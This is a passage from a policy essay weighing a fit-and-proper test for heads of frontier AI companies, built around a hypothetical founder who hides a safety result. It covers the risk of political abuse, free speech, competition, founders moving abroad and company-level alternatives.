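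If there was no such message and Pell told the team to delete the result, the regulator should ask the judge to remove him. Removal alone would achieve little, since he could choose his successor. James Packer still influenced Crown Resorts after he left its board, even though he had a smaller share of the votes than Pell has. The trustee would therefore vote Pell's shares in this case too, choosing among directors nominated by an independent committee. Pell could still vote on a sale of the whole company, because that decision affects the value of his property.

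After two years Pell could ask for his votes back, but he would now have to show that he was fit. If he failed, the judge could order Tarnbrook to convert his shares into ordinary ones with one vote each, leaving him with 11% of the company and 11% of the votes. That is still above the 10% threshold, so he would have to sell a few shares or leave them in the trust. The regulator would not need to find a buyer rich enough to take over the company, which is often the difficulty in forcing out the owner of a casino or a football club. But it would need a law that overrode Tarnbrook's charter, and Pell would probably demand compensation, since control is worth a lot of money.

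A routine review would probably have approved Pell before any of this happened, but it would still have been useful because he would already have been answerable to a regulator when the head of the safety team came forward.

### Who would control the regulator?

Any power to remove the head of an AI company could also be used to threaten one. Events in June 2026 show how this might happen. On 12 June the government put Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, under export controls after researchers at Amazon got around one of its safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and showed that less capable rival models could do the same. It still had to switch off Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, worldwide. It spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return, without any established rules, according to Axios.

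The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way. Sexton raises the suspicion, without establishing it, that officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its relationship with the Department of War broke down. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concerns went beyond one company. The Center for American Progress thought the later clearance of GPT-5.6 had formalised the practice of government approval. But Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

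An order against a person could do more lasting damage than an order against a model. Anthropic got its models back within weeks, but a founder who lost control of a company might never regain it. An independent agency would offer little protection because, as Thomas explains, the president can now remove the leaders of such agencies at will. That follows from *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Thomas would rely instead on a private board whose members the president could not dismiss, but he accepts that any government agency supervising the board would be under political control.

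The best reply is that the government already has dangerous powers and uses them without clear rules. A law with a closed list of criteria, a deadline and review by a judge would be harder to abuse than an export order issued overnight. This reply holds only if the law also stops officials from using their other powers to get the same result. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's standards body would leave the export controls in place, and it cites a warning from the R Street Institute, a think tank, that the controls had become "a standing policy tool". Anthropic's draft bill would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model, and a vetting law would need a similar clause.

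A judge can block an unjust removal but can't protect the company from political pressure before the case reaches court. An AI company could soften its criticism of the government or quietly replace its chief executive to avoid an investigation, even one it would eventually win, much as a broadcaster might when facing a licence review. Anyone who expects a vindictive government therefore has good reason to oppose such a test altogether.

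### Free speech and fair procedure

A fit-and-proper test for the leaders of AI companies could resemble licensing newspaper editors. Hundreds of millions of people get information from AI models, and the people who run the companies influence the models' answers. A government that could choose those people could influence the answers without censoring them.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect American courts to protect as speech the algorithms behind AI models and the text people write with them, but probably not the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They think courts would accept mandatory government approval of models if it had proper procedural safeguards. Vetting people is harder to defend, because a judgement of someone's character can easily include their opinions. Courts have allowed the FCC to vet broadcasters partly because broadcast frequencies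 are limited, and AI companies face no such limit.

The test would be safest if it dealt only with conduct. The case against Pell would be the same whatever he thought of AI. If courts treated the test as a restraint on speech, the regulator might also have to bear more of the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected and to go to court promptly. Making newcomers prove their fitness is therefore the part of the design most likely to fail in court.

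Even a regulator with no political motive can treat people unfairly. In 2024 the Irish Financial Services Appeals Tribunal overturned the Central Bank of Ireland's refusal to approve a candidate for board posts at investment funds, because the procedure had been unfair. The Central Bank then asked Andrea Enria, a former chair of the ECB's supervisory board, to review how it vetted people. Enria found the Irish system broadly in line with those of other countries, but recommended making it clearer, fairer and more open. The Central Bank accepted his recommendations.

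The Central Bank of Ireland had been vetting people for years when it lost that case. A new AI regulator would have no experience, few comparable cases and much richer opponents. It could prevent many of the mistakes by giving advance notice of its concerns, access to the evidence and written reasons, and by leaving the decision to someone who did not lead the investigation, but these steps would take time. A founder could contest every document for a year while his company released several more models, so the judge would need the power to put his votes in trust before the final ruling.

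### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Established companies often benefit from rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. When Sam Altman and others called for an AI licensing agency, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) objected that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive. A fit-and-proper test for leaders could harm competition further. Investors might hesitate to back an unknown founder until the regulator had cleared them, while the heads of the largest companies would already have approval. Rivals could also send the regulator damaging stories about the founder, as applicants for American broadcasting licences once did about each other.

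A $1 billion threshold removes most of this problem, since the cost of a review is trivial for a company spending that much. The founder of a smaller company would face no review, and a company that grew past the threshold could keep operating while the regulator examined its leaders. Competitors could submit evidence but would have no right to take part in the case. Thomas would also have the government supervisor, not the industry body, set the threshold, because existing companies would want one that suited them. Some companies might still hold their spending just below $1 billion, though doing so would make it harder to reach the frontier.

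### Moving abroad

A founder who failed the test could start again in another country, and a company could move abroad to avoid it. Foreign companies that never faced the test might then overtake American ones. Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which no authority can recall after release, as TechCentral notes.

The United States could apply the test to any company that sells advanced AI there. Thomas suggests a similar rule for models, under which cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only if the American body had certified it. He admits that this would not stop a determined individual, but it would reach most business customers. Relocating would also be difficult for a company with American data centres, staff and shareholders.

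The reply is weaker when the test covers people rather than models. Testers can examine a Chinese model in Washington, but they can't interview the developer's safety staff in Beijing or count on seeing its internal emails. The regulator would have to either reject such companies for lack of evidence, which would amount to a trade ban, or accept less evidence from them than from American companies, which would be unfair to the American ones.

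### Founders nobody can replace

Removing a founder could do more harm than leaving him in place. He may understand the technology better than any successor, and the best researchers may leave with him, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do when its board dismissed Altman. If a careful company collapsed because its founder was removed for dishonesty unrelated to safety, a less careful competitor might take the lead.

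Politicians may also step in to save a leader. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Jensen Huang resigning as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, as its board reportedly prepared to remove him. In this account, he had acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly, according to the same account. No regulator had ruled on Huang's fitness, and the board's decision does not show whether he should have stayed. The episode suggests that a regulator trying to remove an important chief executive could face pressure from the president as well as from the company.

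It would help to take away Pell's votes and his say over releases but let him continue to lead research. The regulator could also require every company to name a successor in advance and have that person approved, so that nobody could claim there was no alternative. A successor wouldn't help if the staff were loyal to the founder and refused to work for anyone else. Casino regulators have usually kept large businesses open, and an AI regulator would probably be as reluctant to risk destroying a company worth a trillion dollars, so a founder could protect himself from removal by making himself hard to replace.

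### False reassurance

A government's approval might make everyone else less careful. Directors might question an approved founder less closely, and the public might assume that his company's models were safe. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that certifying a model at one moment does not work when the model keeps changing. People change more slowly than models, but their circumstances can change just as quickly. A founder who was honest when his company was ahead might behave differently when it was losing money and a competitor was about to overtake it.

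Nguyen and colleagues also compare AI companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A vetting agency funded by the companies would invite the same suspicion, so the money should come from a levy that no company could withhold.

The regulator could reduce the risk by publishing what it had and had not checked, and by forbidding companies to advertise the result. It could say, for instance, that it had found no evidence of dishonesty in Pell's record and had not examined his models. Many people would still hear only that he had passed. Accepting weaker tests of models in exchange for vetting the people who run the companies would therefore be a mistake.

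### Lighter alternatives

Legislators could use notification for everyone, including chief executives. The company would check the person and tell the regulator, which would have 30 days to object. This would be cheaper and would give politicians less leverage, because officials would have to make a case against the person and could not block an appointment by delaying it. But the regulator would depend on the company's own checks, and at Tarnbrook the company would be checking the man who controlled it. Notification is enough for an ordinary director whom the rest of the board can outvote.

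The other alternative is to regulate only the companies, as most legislators are trying to do. Several states already have such laws, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. In Congress, senators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to put their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026. Their independent oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

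In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI considers existing laws inadequate because none requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. It wants binding government standards and a fair procedure for restricting models that break them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would eventually give an outside supervisor the power to stop a system. Neither plan requires anyone to judge a founder's character.

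Tarnbrook shows how the three approaches differ:

| Approach | Before Pell misled the board | After the regulator found out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of leaders and controllers | It would probably have approved him | It could seek his removal and put his votes in trust |
| Notification with a power to object | It would have had no reason to object | It could do nothing more, unless the law also covered people already in post |
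| Duties on companies alone | A rule could have sent the test result straight to the board | It could fine Tarnbrook or stop the model, but Pell would stay in control |

Duties on companies are better at preventing the deception. A rule that safety staff must send their results directly to every director would cost almost nothing and would have made it harder for Pell to mislead the board. But he could still have elected directors who did not mind the results. If he paid the fines and carried on, the regulator would have to keep punishing the company for decisions that one man controlled.

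Company duties are also more likely to become law. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang's actions showed why "he cannot be trusted", but she called for Congress to regulate the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Members of both parties support compulsory risk rules for frontier developers, though a Democratic Congress and a Republican president may not agree on a law (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

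Starting with the companies would also give regulators better evidence about their leaders. A regulator that began vetting AI leaders tomorrow would have little to go on except interviews, press reports and criminal records. If companies first had to record who made each important safety decision and who objected, the regulator would have several years of these records by the time it had to judge a real case like Mr Pell's.
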